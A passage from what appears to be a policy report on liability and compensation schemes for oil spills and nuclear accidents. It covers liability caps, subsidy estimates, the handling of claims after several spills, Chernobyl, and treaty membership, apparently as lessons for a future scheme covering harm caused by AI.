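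According to the World Nuclear Association, compensation had passed 11 trillion yen by late 2025, more than 90 times the security required by law. The table compares that sum with the money that existing schemes would provide. It uses exchange rates of 155 yen to the dollar, 1.16 dollars to the euro and 1.44 dollars to the SDR.

| Scheme | Amount | US dollars, about | Share of Fukushima compensation |
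|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima compensation so far | Over 11 trillion yen | 71 billion | |
| Security under Japanese law | 120 billion yen | 0.8 billion | 1% |
| CSC, assuming wide membership | 600 million SDR | 0.9 billion | 1% |
| Paris and Brussels Conventions | €1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 2% |
| American insurance and reactor owners' pool | 16 billion dollars | 16 billion | 23% |

Victims might get more than these guaranteed sums, because some member states don't cap their operators' liability and a government can always add money. But foreign victims could not count on the extra money. Japan's government was helping its own citizens, and it can recover the money from the country's power companies. A parliament seems much less likely to vote tens of billions of dollars within six months for people who live mostly in other countries.

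The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, argues that government decisions made the bill far larger than the accident alone would have. It says the authorities kept people out of areas with low radiation for years and ordered generous payments. It also notes that the roughly 300,000 victims of the tsunami received less than half as much in total as the nuclear evacuees. Nobody was liable for the tsunami, so the comparison shows how much claimants gain from having a liable operator backed by a state. The association may be right that shorter evacuations would have cost less. But an insurer or fund must expect governments to be cautious after a release, and households barred from their homes suffer that loss whether or not the order was wise.

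### The dispute over limits

Critics of liability limits, among them the Belgian law-and-economics scholar Michael Faure, argue that a limit is a hidden subsidy and that it weakens the operator's reasons for care. An operator that will never pay for the worst damage has less reason to prevent it:

```
Cost to society  = cost of safety + probability x damage
Cost to operator = cost of safety + probability x liability limit
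```

Suppose a safety measure costs 2 million dollars a year and halves the yearly risk of a 70-billion-dollar accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It reduces expected damage by 3.5 million dollars a year, which is more than it costs. But if the operator's liability is capped at 800 million dollars, the measure reduces its expected liability by only 40,000 dollars a year, so liability would give it almost no incentive to adopt the measure. The operator may still adopt it to avoid losing its plant in an accident, or because a regulator orders it.

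The limit also affects which power plants companies build. If taxpayers or victims carry the largest risks, nuclear electricity looks artificially cheap next to sources that have no such protection. In *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, Faure and Tom Vanden Borre (2008) therefore preferred the American pool, which reactor owners finance, to the international conventions.

Insurers need a ceiling on each policy, as defenders of liability caps argue, but the operator's liability need not be capped. Japan built a large nuclear industry without such a limit. The argument for a cap is stronger in a new industry whose investors will not risk the whole company, as was the case for reactor firms in the 1950s.

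They also argue that an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company is worth no more than its assets. After Fukushima, for example, TEPCO's net assets could have covered less than a quarter of the compensation. In the example above, bankruptcy works like a liability limit. If the operator had 20 billion dollars to lose, the safety measure would save it 1 million dollars a year. That saving is still less than the measure costs, but it is 25 times the saving under the 800-million-dollar limit. Unlimited liability therefore improves incentives for a company with substantial assets, but changes very little for a company that owns a single ship.

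The best argument for limiting liability is that a smaller, certain sum is better than a larger one that may never arrive. The *Prestige* claimants have received their treaty money, while the two states' claim against the insurer has led to 13 years of legal disputes in London and Luxembourg. But compulsory insurance and the Fund made the treaty money certain, and a law can require both without limiting the operator's liability above the amount they provide. Whether a legislature still has to offer a limit depends on how badly it wants the industry and whether the industry can go elsewhere.

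### Putting a price on the subsidy

The subsidy is the expected yearly cost of damage above the liability limit. Economists have tried to estimate it mainly for American reactors. In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) used the premiums that insurers charged for the first layer of cover to infer how likely insurers thought larger losses were, up to an assumed worst case. They put the subsidy at about 60 million dollars a year per reactor before 1982, and about 22 million after Congress enlarged the reactor owners' pool in 1988.

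Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found an error in that calculation and corrected the figure for the later period to about 2.3 million dollars. The Congressional Budget Office, the U.S. Congress's economic analysts, estimated about 600,000 dollars in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008).

Soon after the Fukushima accident, the insurance consultancy Versicherungsforen Leipzig (2011) estimated the cost of full nuclear insurance in a study commissioned by the German renewable energy federation. It assumed that the worst accident would cost about €6 trillion, and calculated premiums from 14 euro cents to more than 67 euros per kilowatt-hour. The upper figure results largely from requiring the industry to save the whole sum within ten years.

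The World Nuclear Association reports that insurers have suggested they could provide 10 to 15 billion dollars of extra cover for 0.1 to 0.2 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The table converts the American estimates to the same unit without adjusting for inflation, assuming a large reactor that produces 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
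| Dubin and Rothwell, before 1982 | Average uncovered damage | 0.75 US cents |
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | Average uncovered damage | 0.28 US cents |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same, corrected | 0.03 US cents |
| Congressional Budget Office | Value of the American limit | Under 0.01 US cents |
| Insurers, as reported by the World Nuclear Association | Price of 10 to 15 billion dollars of extra cover | 0.1 to 0.2 US cents |
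| Versicherungsforen Leipzig | Price of full cover | 14 euro cents to 67 euros |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about a million, mostly because of the assumptions behind them. If the yearly risk of a severe accident is 1 in a million and the uncovered damage is 10 billion dollars, the average cost is 10,000 dollars per reactor a year. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the damage is 70 billion dollars, the average cost is 7 million dollars. Severe accidents have been too rare for anyone to choose confidently between those numbers. The studies also measure different things, and an insurer charges much more than the long-run average cost because it must hold capital ready for a loss that may come next year.

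The historical record allows a rough check. The world's power reactors have had two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 10,000 reactor-years. If each caused 70 billion dollars of uncovered damage, the average cost would be 7 million dollars a year per reactor, or about 0.09 cents per kilowatt-hour. This is close to the insurers' price and well above the Congressional Budget Office's figure, though two accidents are far too few for a reliable rate, and modern reactors may be safer.

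Electricity customers would hardly notice an extra tenth of a cent per unit, so cost is a weak argument against higher limits. It is much harder to find someone who will keep tens of billions of dollars available for an accident that may never happen. The insurers' suggestion also depended on a narrower definition of nuclear damage, and they would not cover injuries that appear up to 30 years later, although some of the conventions require that cover. Even 15 billion dollars would pay only about a fifth of the Fukushima compensation.

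## Deciding which losses count and paying claims

More than a third of the Spanish court's *Prestige* award was for environmental and moral damage, which the Fund would have refused to compensate however much money it had. A compensation scheme has to define which losses count, set a deadline for claims and specify which court decides. It also needs people who can get money to what may be tens of thousands of victims.

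### The losses that count

Under the CLC, "pollution damage" means loss or damage that escaped oil causes outside the ship by contamination. The owner of an oiled boat can claim for cleaning or replacing it. A sailor hurt in an explosion on board cannot claim under the treaty, since contamination did not cause the injury. Anyone who takes reasonable steps to prevent or reduce the pollution can recover the cost. People harmed by those steps can also claim, for instance if clean-up lorries damage a farm track.

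Claims for lost income are harder to decide, because a spill also hurts people whose property the oil never touched. The Fund requires a close enough link between the contamination and the loss. It considers how near the business is to the polluted area, how much it depends on that area, whether it had other customers or supplies, and whether it belongs to the local economy. Fishers in closed waters and beachfront hotels usually qualify. After the tanker *Braer* was wrecked on Shetland in 1993, a company on the Scottish mainland claimed because Shetland's salmon farms had stopped buying its young fish. The Scottish courts rejected the claim as too indirect.

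For damage to the environment itself, the treaty covers only the cost of reasonable restoration measures that someone has taken or will take, and puts no price on dead seabirds or dirty water. When the tanker *Volgoneft 139* broke up in the Kerch Strait in 2007, a Russian environmental agency claimed about 6 billion roubles, based on a fixed charge for each tonne of oil spilled. A Russian court rejected the claim. The rule ties every payment to a cost that assessors can check, and it prevents a government from using a formula to claim money that other claimants need. But the shipowner and the Fund pay nothing for environmental damage that nobody can repair.

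The original nuclear conventions covered death, injury and damage to property, and left most other losses to national law. In one English case, radioactive dust greatly reduced the value of the Merlin family's house near the Sellafield nuclear site. In 1990 the High Court held that the dust had not damaged the property in the legal sense, so the family recovered nothing.

The 1997 revision of the Vienna Convention, the CSC of the same year and the 2004 revision of the Paris Convention added four types of loss:

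- economic loss that follows from an injury or from damage to property;
- the cost of reasonable measures to restore a significantly damaged environment;
- income lost by people who earn their living from that environment, such as fishers and hotel owners;
- the cost of preventive measures, and any loss that those measures cause.

The last addition may be worth the most, since evacuation orders led to much of the compensation after Fukushima. It also applies when an accident creates a grave and imminent threat but no radiation escapes. The revisions would probably not have helped the Merlins much, because a fall in the price of a house is not lost income. Under the treaties, the law of the court hearing the case determines how far each of the four additions extends, so compensation for a fisher in a neighbouring country depends on what the accident state's legislature has chosen to cover.

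### Deadlines

| Treaty | Injury claims | Other claims | Where victims sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLC and 1992 Fund | 3 years from the damage, and at most 6 from the spill | Same | Any member state where the oil did damage |
| Paris and Vienna, original versions | 10 years from the accident | Same | State of the accident |
| Paris and Vienna, revised versions | 30 years from the accident | 10 years | State of the accident |
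| CSC annex | 10 years, or longer if the operator's cover lasts longer | Same | State of the accident |

Nuclear states may also require victims to claim within a few years of learning about the damage and who is liable for it.

Oil damage shows quickly, but claimants can still run out of time because submitting a claim form does not stop the three-year clock. *Princess Empress* (2025), an IOPC Funds notice to people harmed by that Philippine spill, warned in October 2025 that they had three years from the sinking to reach an agreement. Claimants who have not settled by then have to sue, even if the assessor caused the delay.

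Harm from radiation takes longer to appear. Children began to develop thyroid cancer about four years after Chernobyl, and other cancers can take decades, so the original ten-year limit would have shut out many of the people the conventions were meant to protect. The later thirty-year limit is much better, but claimants must still prove that radiation caused their illness, and doctors usually cannot tell whether radiation caused a particular cancer.

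### Suing at home or abroad

Victims of oil pollution normally sue at home, with local lawyers and in the local language. They can collect on a judgment against the 1992 Fund because it can be sued in every member state and must pay what the court awards, up to its ceiling. The drawback is that several courts may be deciding claims on the same limited sum, as happened after the *Prestige*.

If a Belgian reactor contaminates a French farmer's field, the farmer has to find a Belgian lawyer. The revised Paris and Vienna Conventions make this easier in two ways. The state where the accident happened must give jurisdiction to a single court, and any state may sue there on behalf of its nationals and residents, with their consent. France could therefore bring thousands of farmers' claims together. But a government may be slow to sue, or unwilling to quarrel with a neighbour.

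The better rule for victims depends on the size of their losses and whether the money will run out. A fisher who has lost a few hundred dollars will not hire a lawyer abroad, however fair the court. If the damage is many times the money available, having one court divide all the money prevents those who sue first from using it up before slower claimants are paid.

Victims who sue in their home courts may also not get a hearing. American sailors who had helped with the relief operation off Fukushima sued TEPCO in California from 2012. Japan then belonged to no nuclear liability treaty, so no rule sent all claims to a single court, and American judges spent years deciding whether to hear the case. They dismissed it in 2019, partly out of deference to Japan's interest in handling the claims, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2020 without any court having ruled on whether radiation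 had made the sailors ill.

### From the beach to the payment: the *Princess Empress*

Most oil victims never go near a court, because the Fund and the ship's insurer open a claims office together. The largest recent operation of this kind followed the sinking of the *Princess Empress* off the Philippine island of Mindoro on 28 February 2023, with 800,000 litres of fuel oil on board. The IOPC Funds' *Princess Empress* (2026), a progress report, shows how the claims moved:

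1. The office opened in the town of Calapan on 31 March 2023. Its staff travelled to temporary centres in places that were hard to reach and interviewed each claimant briefly, then helped them complete the claim.
2. Few fishers had documents to prove their income, so the insurer and the Fund hired fisheries experts from a local university to study how the spill had affected fishing in each area.
3. While the study was under way, the office paid 117 million pesos to 8,825 fishers on a provisional basis, starting in September 2023.
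4. The experts finished in March 2024. The Fund and the insurer then approved 23,238 fishers' claims, followed by those of 9,030 fish traders in October 2024 and another 2,697 claims in February 2025.
5. Most claimants had no bank account, so a remittance company paid them. Each round took months.

By the end of 2025, the office had registered 40,842 claims and paid 36,873. The operation was nearly over, and the totals had risen only slightly by 12 March 2026.

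| Type of loss | Claims | Amount claimed (million pesos) | Claims paid | Amount paid (million pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up and prevention | 80 | 2,016.9 | 52 | 1,636.3 |
| Fishing | 37,885 | 1,896.0 | 35,097 | 1,146.4 |
| Tourism | 2,901 | 125.7 | 1,729 | 5.6 |
| Property | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40,869 | 4,038.9 | 36,878 | 2,788.4 |

The average payment for a fishing claim was about 32,700 pesos (some 550 US dollars). Fewer than 60 clean-up claims received more money than all the fishers together. Some of these claims came from the shipowner, who can claim alongside the victims for reasonable spending on limiting the pollution. The clean-up payments did not reduce the fishers' compensation here, because the total was far below the 203 million SDR ceiling. If the total had exceeded the ceiling, they would have.

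Assessors cannot always verify the losses of people without records. The Fund and the insurer approved about 60 per cent of the amount claimed by people in the fishing trade but only a tenth of the amount claimed by tourism businesses, and rejected 885 tourism claims because they found no evidence of a loss from the pollution. Some of those claims may have been inflated, but a small guesthouse with a real loss and no books would have looked the same to the assessors.

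The Philippine government submitted its main claims later than the fishers did, in late 2025, a few months before the deadline. Seven agencies had to sue the owner, the insurer and the Fund to protect their rights. The Coast Guard has asked for 268 million pesos, which the experts provisionally assessed at 27 million, pending more information from the Coast Guard. The Fund hopes to settle the government's claims out of court.

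The *Terranova*, which capsized in Manila Bay during a typhoon on 25 July 2024, has produced even more claims, but compensation has been slower. According to the IOPC Funds, the claims offices had collected 41,516 claims by the end of 2025, and the experts had only just issued their first assessments, for the province of Bataan. The Fund expected to start paying compensation in early 2026, about a year and a half after the sinking. The first *Princess Empress* fishers to be paid had waited seven months, because the office there paid them something before the experts' study was finished.

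Even so, a claims office is far quicker than litigation. The tanker *Solar 1* sank in the Guimaras Strait, also in the Philippines, in August 2006. According to the IOPC Funds (2026), a claim by 967 fishers was still before the Philippine courts in 2026, and the Fund was preparing its evidence.

### Oil across a border: the *Marine Honour*

On 14 June 2024, the dredger *Vox Maxima* struck the tanker *Marine Honour* at a terminal in Singapore. About 817 cubic metres of fuel oil spilled, and some of it reached the Malaysian state of Johor. The tanker's owner was strictly liable even though the tanker was not moving.

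Malaysia and Singapore both belong to the CLC and the 1992 Fund, so Malaysian fishers could claim on the same terms as a Singapore hotel. Their claims proceeded as follows:

- **June 2024.** Singapore's transport minister said that his government had told Malaysia it could claim clean-up costs from the tanker's insurer, as Mothership (2024) reported. Malaysian press reports put the number of affected fishers in Johor at nearly 200.
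- **July 2024.** The insurer and the Fund opened a claims office next to the terminal in Singapore.
- **August 2025.** A claims manager met the fishers' association in Pengerang, on the Johor coast.
- **December 2025.** Experts from a Malaysian university, whom the Fund had hired, spent four days in Pengerang interviewing fishers.
- **March 2026.** The experts were still assessing the claims.

The Fund had 137 claims from fishers at the end of 2025 and 139 by 16 March 2026. They totalled 622,562 ringgit, about 150,000 US dollars, according to the IOPC Funds' *Marine Honour* (2026). That is well under 1 per cent of the 76 million Singapore dollars that all 595 claimants sought.

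*Spill to Support*, by Iskandar and Mohamad, two members of the university team, describes the interviews. Few fishers had receipts, because they bought their gear informally, repaired it bit by bit and sold their catch through middlemen. The team therefore compared what the fishers said with catch records, market prices and the accounts of fish dealers and gear suppliers. It found that many fishers had claimed less than they had lost. Its figures were not final, and two of the assessors wrote the article. If the figures hold, a system that relied only on claim forms would have underpaid the poorest claimants.

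The border made no difference to the fishers' rights, but they seem to have waited longer than others. In March 2025, nine months after the spill, the Fund agreed to pay the insurer 11 million US dollars provisionally for the clean-up, which had cost far more than the insurer's limit of 7.9 million Singapore dollars. Nobody interviewed the fishers at length until nine months later. They wanted very small sums, and the Fund could have made small early payments, as it had in Mindoro.

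If the fishers and the Fund cannot agree, the fishers can sue in Malaysia, though to be safe they would need to file by 14 June 2027. If the accident had instead happened at a reactor on the terminal site, and both countries had joined the same nuclear convention, the fishers would have had to sue in Singapore over claims averaging about 1,100 dollars. Singapore's law would have determined how far they could recover lost income.

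The dredger's owner may still pay part of the cost. In October 2024 the Singapore High Court let it limit its liability to 18.4 million SDR (about 32 million Singapore dollars), and the Fund has given notice that it will claim against that sum. Meanwhile, victims have not had to prove which ship was at fault.

### The entry test and the *Bow Jubail*

The Johor fishers could claim because of their location. Indonesia's nearest islands are a short ferry ride from Singapore, but Indonesia is not a member of the 1992 Fund, so fishers there could not have claimed from the Fund for the same oil. The Fund also checks that the cargo was persistent oil, meaning oil heavy enough to stay in the water instead of quickly evaporating, and that the vessel was a "ship" as the CLC defines it. Any scheme, including one for AI harm, needs a test of this kind, and lawyers will dispute borderline cases whenever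 money depends on them.

A "ship" is a seagoing vessel built or adapted to carry oil in bulk as cargo. A tanker that can also carry other cargoes counts only while it carries oil and on any voyage after that, unless someone proves that no residues of the oil remain on board. The *Bow Jubail*, a Norwegian oil and chemical tanker, was empty when it hit a jetty in Rotterdam on 23 June 2018 and spilled about 217 tonnes of its own fuel into the port. It had delivered persistent oil on its previous voyage, and the crew had since washed the tanks and sent the washings ashore.

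The owner argued that the tanks were clean and that the ship therefore came under the Bunkers Convention, the treaty on spills of ships' fuel, and a general limit on shipowners' liability. The Dutch courts disagreed at every level, and on 31 March 2023 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands confirmed that the CLC applied because the owner had not proved that the tanks were free of residues. The UK P&I Club's *IOPC Funds Amended Guidance for Member States on the definition of 'ship'* (2026), a circular to shipowners, puts the difference between the general limit and the CLC limit at only about 1.6 million SDR.

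The larger gain for the victims was access to the 1992 Fund, which does not cover bunker spills. Without the Fund, they would have shared roughly €17.5 million. They have claimed nearly twice that, mostly for clean-up, damaged property and ship delays while parts of the port were closed. A small residue of old cargo could therefore determine whether a shipping line in Rotterdam recovered all of its accepted loss or perhaps half of it.

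The argument also used up the time victims had to sue. Their rights would have expired before the Supreme Court ruled, so 57 claimants brought 29 lawsuits in case the ruling went their way. By 2 March 2026, nearly eight years after the spill, the Fund and the insurer had paid 36 of 44 claims, a total of €10.95 million, according to the IOPC Funds' *Bow Jubail* (2026). The largest claims, from the Dutch state and the port authority, were still being assessed.

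Member states worried that other courts would follow the Dutch reading. One explanation for the ruling was that there was no standard way to show that a tanker was free of residues, so member states approved a procedure in November 2025. The Fund published it in December as an addition to its guidance on the meaning of "ship". Residues now mean remnants large enough to pose "a material pollution risk". If the crew has cleaned the tanks, pumps and pipes as the MARPOL convention on pollution from ships requires, the ship's completed oil record book, countersigned by the master, is enough to show that no residues remain, unless someone produces evidence to the contrary.

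The new procedure makes outcomes easier to predict, and shipowners no longer have to prove that the tanks contain no oil residue at all. But it leaves victims worse off, because the crew keeps the record book, the master works for the owner, and a harbour business with an oiled quay has no way of knowing what was in the tanks. The *Bow Jubail* might well have passed, given how thoroughly its crew had washed it. The guidance does not bind national courts.

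Uncertainty over whether a vessel counts as a "ship" can keep a case open for many years. The Fund still lists the 2009 *Redfferm* incident in Nigeria as open, and Nigeria's delegation acknowledged in November 2025 that the vessel's status was still uncertain.

### The *Volgoneft* tankers

Two much larger spills may raise the same question. On 15 December 2024 the Russian tankers *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239* broke apart in a storm in the Kerch Strait, between Russia and Crimea, and released several thousand tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Russia's delegation told the IOPC Funds that the country had cleaned about 1,500 kilometres of coast by 17 October 2025 and had collected more than 183,000 tonnes of contaminated sand and soil by early November.

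Both tankers were carrying oil, so residues are not an issue, but it is less clear whether they were "seagoing". They were more than fifty years old, and their type was designed for rivers and sheltered coastal waters. Ukraine's delegation called them clearly unfit for the open sea. But that concerns their condition, and a ship at sea still counts as a ship if it is unseaworthy. The Fund also paid claims for the *Volgoneft 139*, a tanker of the same series, after the 2007 spill in the same strait. On that precedent the two tankers would probably qualify, but the Fund has not had to decide because Russia has not applied.

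The location of the damage could be harder to settle than the type of vessel. The treaties cover damage in the territory and waters of member states, and Russia is a member of the 1992 Fund while Ukraine is only an observer. Claims for the Russian coast near the port of Kavkaz would meet this requirement, but a claim for oil on Crimea's beaches would force the Fund to decide whose territory Crimea is. Ukraine has urged member states not to let Russia use the Fund to legitimise the occupation.

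The Fund would also postpone paying any claim from the Russian government, because contributions from Russian companies are more than two years overdue. It could still pay fishers and hotels.

In November 2025 Russia's delegation said that several authorities were still considering whether to apply. In February 2026 the IOPC Funds listed the papers planned for their next meeting, and none were about the two tankers. People on the Black Sea coast do not need Moscow's permission to claim, but they risk losing the right to compensation if they have not settled or sued by 15 December 2027.

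## Getting states to join and to keep paying

Malaysian fishers could claim compensation from the 1992 Fund for the *Marine Honour* spill only because Malaysia had joined the Fund. Such cross-border claims depend on what lawyers call treaty relations. Two states have treaty relations when they belong to the same liability treaty, or to treaties linked by another agreement.

### Which states have to belong

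For oil pollution, only the state where the damage occurs has to be a member of the 1992 Fund. The tanker's flag and the place of the accident make no difference, so a coastal government can protect its people by joining on its own. Brazil has not joined, so when crude oil washed up along more than 2,000 kilometres of its coast in 2019, fishers there had no claim on the Fund.

Victims of a nuclear accident are generally covered only if both their own country and the country where the reactor stands have joined a liability convention. The reactor country's membership matters more, because that country's law makes the operator liable and its courts hear the claims. The revised Paris Convention also covers damage in countries that have no nuclear installations, even if they have not joined any convention.

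The amended convention is less generous to countries that have nuclear installations than to those that don't. Eight of the 16 parties, including France, Germany and Spain, have reserved the right to pay foreign victims less than the €700 million minimum if the victims' own country does not offer equivalent benefits, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol to amend the Convention on Third Party Liability*. A country that makes its own operators liable for only a few million dollars therefore can't count on full compensation from France for its victims.

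Treaty relations also protect the industry. The claimants in five Fukushima lawsuits in American federal courts included the American sailors who sued TEPCO and Japanese citizens with no connection to the United States. The defendants included several of TEPCO's suppliers. The channelling rule in Japanese law would have protected the suppliers, but without a treaty between the two countries, American judges did not have to apply it. The last two suits ended in May 2021, ten years after the accident.

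### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Wind and rain spread radioactive caesium and iodine over much of Europe. Governments restricted the sale of milk, vegetables and meat, and the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from most of Eastern Europe for several weeks.

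The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention, so farmers abroad had no operator to claim against and no court that had to hear them. Their own governments paid instead:

- West Germany's atomic energy act already let residents claim from the federal government if they could not recover from a foreign operator. Under that rule and related schemes, it paid the equivalent of about €240 million.
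- Sweden compensated farmers and Sami reindeer herders, whose animals had eaten contaminated lichen.
- Britain restricted the movement of some 4 million sheep on about 9,700 farms and paid farmers for the extra work of testing and marking them. It lifted the last restrictions in 2012.

Britain reserved its right to claim against the Soviet Union, but no government pursued a claim. Moscow denied that it owed anything and argued that foreign governments had taken excessive precautions. Five years earlier Canada had recovered half of its claim over the crash of the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, but both countries belonged to a treaty that made the launching state absolutely liable.

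No such treaty covered reactors. A claimant government would have had to rely on general international law, and lawyers disagreed about whether a claim under it required proof of carelessness. The Soviet Union did not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Western governments wanted its cooperation on reactor safety. Several also had reactors of their own and probably did not want to set a precedent that others could use against them.

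Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention would not have helped Chernobyl's victims much. West Germany, Sweden and Britain belonged to the Paris Convention, and nothing then connected the two, so their farmers would still have had no claim. Victims in Vienna states would have shared a sum that could lawfully have been as low as 5 million dollars. Many of them had lost income because of a precautionary ban, a loss the original conventions did not clearly cover.

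Governments dealt first with the least burdensome duties. By September 1986 they had adopted conventions on giving early notice of an accident and on helping the country affected. The Joint Protocol, which links the Paris and Vienna conventions, followed in 1988. Under it, only the convention to which the reactor's country belongs applies to an accident. The larger reforms took until 1997, when states revised the Vienna Convention and adopted the CSC, which is also open to states that have joined neither of the older treaties.

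Russia joined the Vienna Convention in 2005 but has not joined the Joint Protocol. Finland is in the Paris group and has joined the protocol. If an accident at Russia's Leningrad plant, on the Gulf of Finland, contaminated Finnish farms, the farmers would therefore have no more right to Russian compensation under these treaties than Swedish farmers had in 1986.

### Who belongs now

The 1992 Fund had 122 members in January 2026, and the Supplementary Fund had 33, according to the IOPC Funds' *Status of the 1992 Fund Convention and the Supplementary Fund Protocol* (2026). The Solomon Islands had by then deposited the papers to join both from 27 November 2026, which brings the totals to 123 and 34. The United States attends meetings only as an observer, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong.

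| Treaty | Members | Among those outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 Fund | 123 | United States, mainland China, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia |
| Supplementary Fund | 34 | India, Singapore, the Philippines |
| Paris Convention (revised) | 16 | All states outside the mainly western European group |
| Vienna Convention (original) | Just over 40 | United States, China, Japan, South Korea |
| Vienna Convention (revised) | 15 in 2021 | Russia, Ukraine |
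| Joint Protocol | About 30 | Russia, and all the states in neither convention |
| CSC | 12 | France, United Kingdom, Russia, China |

China, South Korea, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran operate power reactors but belong to none of the nuclear liability treaties. China and South Korea together have more than 80 reactors, around a fifth of the world's total. The countries that have joined are split among different treaties. The United States, Japan, India and Canada are in the CSC, France and Britain are in the Paris group, and Russia is in the original Vienna Convention, so these three groups have no treaty relations with one another.

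In September 2011, six months after Fukushima, the IAEA's members endorsed a plan that called for a worldwide liability regime. Over the next decade the revised Vienna Convention grew from six parties to 15, and the United Arab Emirates was the only newcomer with working power reactors. The CSC gained seven parties, including Japan, India and Canada, and by 2021 it covered about 40 per cent of the world's reactors. The Paris group had 23 per cent, and its share is likely to fall because most new plants are being built elsewhere.

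### What membership costs and what it brings

The oil funds are cheap insurance for a small coastal state. Each member of the Supplementary Fund pays as if it received at least 1 million tonnes of oil a year. If that fund paid out its maximum, the Solomon Islands would owe about £630,000, at the 63 pence a tonne calculated earlier. In return, its people could claim on up to 750 million SDR for a single spill.

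Joining costs more for a large importer. China receives about 500 million tonnes of crude a year by sea. If the mainland joined the 1992 Fund, its companies would pay about a quarter of each levy, or roughly £9 million of the £34.5 million that the assembly approved in November 2025. That is very little for an economy of China's size, so cost only partly explains why the mainland has not joined, though most of the money would go to spills elsewhere.

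Mainland victims have much less protection as a result. The mainland belongs to the CLC, so the shipowner is liable up to the convention's limit. Above that, China has a domestic fund that paid at most 30 million yuan (about 4 million US dollars) per spill when it began in 2012. Other countries lose too, because China's imports would be enough to trigger the 1992 Fund's higher ceiling if it joined, which would add nearly 100 million SDR to the money available for a spill in any member state.

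The United States stayed out of the oil treaties because its own law was more generous. In 1984 states had agreed to raise the treaties' limits, but the conditions for the increase to take effect were hard to meet without counting American oil imports. Then the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 instead of ratifying. The act lets each American coastal state impose further liability, including unlimited liability, which the treaties would have prevented. It also sets higher federal limits, now about 2,500 dollars per gross ton for a large double-hulled tanker. The owner of the 100,000-ton tanker in the earlier example could owe about 250 million dollars in American waters, against 93 million under the CLC.

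The 1984 texts never took effect. States adopted most of their content again in the 1992 treaties, which had easier conditions for entry into force and still apply today. Waiting for the largest payer delayed better cover for the other countries by about a decade.

Nuclear treaties impose costs on governments and operators before any accident. In 2007, China's State Council set the operator's liability at 300 million yuan, with up to 800 million more from the treasury. Together these come to about 155 million dollars, little more than a third of what the CSC requires a member to guarantee. If China joined, it would have to find the rest and also promise money for accidents in other countries.

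Some countries have accepted that cost because the industry wanted membership. India joined the CSC hoping to attract foreign reactor suppliers. Japan's ratification in January 2015 brought the treaty into force and reduced the legal risk for American companies that might help clean up Fukushima. Countries without reactors have no suppliers to attract, and joining can mean giving up claims that their courts would otherwise hear, which is part of Austria's objection. Only a few of these countries have joined, among them Benin, Ghana and Montenegro.

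Governments also object when foreign courts or treaties interfere with their power. A 1962 convention on nuclear-powered ships covered warships, which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept, so it never took effect.

Joining as a group can be slow even when no state objects. European Union members of the Paris Convention had to ratify its 2004 revision together, so all of them had to wait for the slowest parliament. Switzerland ratified in 2009 and Norway in 2010, but both waited until 2022 for the new liability amounts to apply.

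### Thirty-one years for hazardous cargo

In 1996 states adopted a convention that would compensate damage from chemicals, gases and other hazardous and noxious substances (HNS) in the same way as damage from oil. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, governments held back from joining because of problems in reporting cargo and calculating contributions, above all for liquefied natural gas (LNG). The 1996 text charged the LNG levy to whoever owned the cargo just before unloading, often a foreign company that the receiving country could not force to pay. A protocol adopted in 2010 made the receiver pay the levy instead.

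The new version needed 12 states, four of them with merchant fleets of at least 2 million gross tons, and 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo in the previous year. Meeting those conditions took another 16 years, although some governments had been ready for much of that time. Sweden told the IOPC Funds in April 2025 that its laws and cargo reports had been in place for years, but that it would wait for Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The four had planned to ratify that summer, but a German federal election delayed them (IOPC Funds, 2025).

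They were cautious because an importer in the first country to join would help pay for every accident, while a competitor across the border would pay nothing. Ports such as Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg compete for the same cargoes. The European chemical industry's association, which supports the treaty, told the same meeting that the treaty's success depended on many countries joining, and asked for a common EU effort to keep competition fair.

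The four ratified in April 2026. The treaty met its conditions for entry into force on 29 May and will take effect on 29 November 2027, according to MarineLink's *IMO treaty on Hazardous and Noxious Cargo to Enter into Force* (2026). It covers more than 2,000 substances and pays for deaths, injuries, fires and explosions as well as pollution, up to 250 million SDR (about 360 million US dollars) per incident. If the money runs short, claims for death and injury have priority. Importers will pay into the fund only after an accident.

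The 12 members already have influence over other countries' ships. About 65,000 vessels will need an insurance certificate, because the treaty sets no minimum ship size for the requirement. According to Mondaq, a Maltese ship will need one to enter a member's port whether or not Malta joins. Ships from countries outside the treaty will have to get their certificates from a member government. Delegations at the November 2025 sessions worried about this burden, but it also gives a country with a large registry a good reason to join.

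In May 2026 the IOPC Funds' members agreed that the HNS Fund would share the IOPC Funds' London secretariat and Director, according to *Headquarters of HNS Fund to be co-located with IOPC Funds Secretariat* (2026), a notice on the HNS Convention's website. The HNS Fund will therefore not have to build its own administration from scratch.

### Liability treaties that never took effect

Other attempts to extend liability rules to dangerous activities have done worse.

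| Treaty | Adopted | What it covers | Ratifications needed | Ratifications received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano Convention | 1993 | Activities dangerous to the environment, in Europe | 3 | None |
| Basel Protocol | 1999 | International shipments of hazardous waste | 20 | About a dozen |
| Kiev Protocol | 2003 | Industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers and lakes | 16 | 1 |

The Lugano Convention made the operators of a long list of activities strictly liable, with no limit on the amount. Insurers therefore had no maximum payout on which to base their premiums, and the list was so broad that no single industry had a reason to support the treaty. The European Union later passed its own directive on environmental damage, which gave its members even less reason to ratify.

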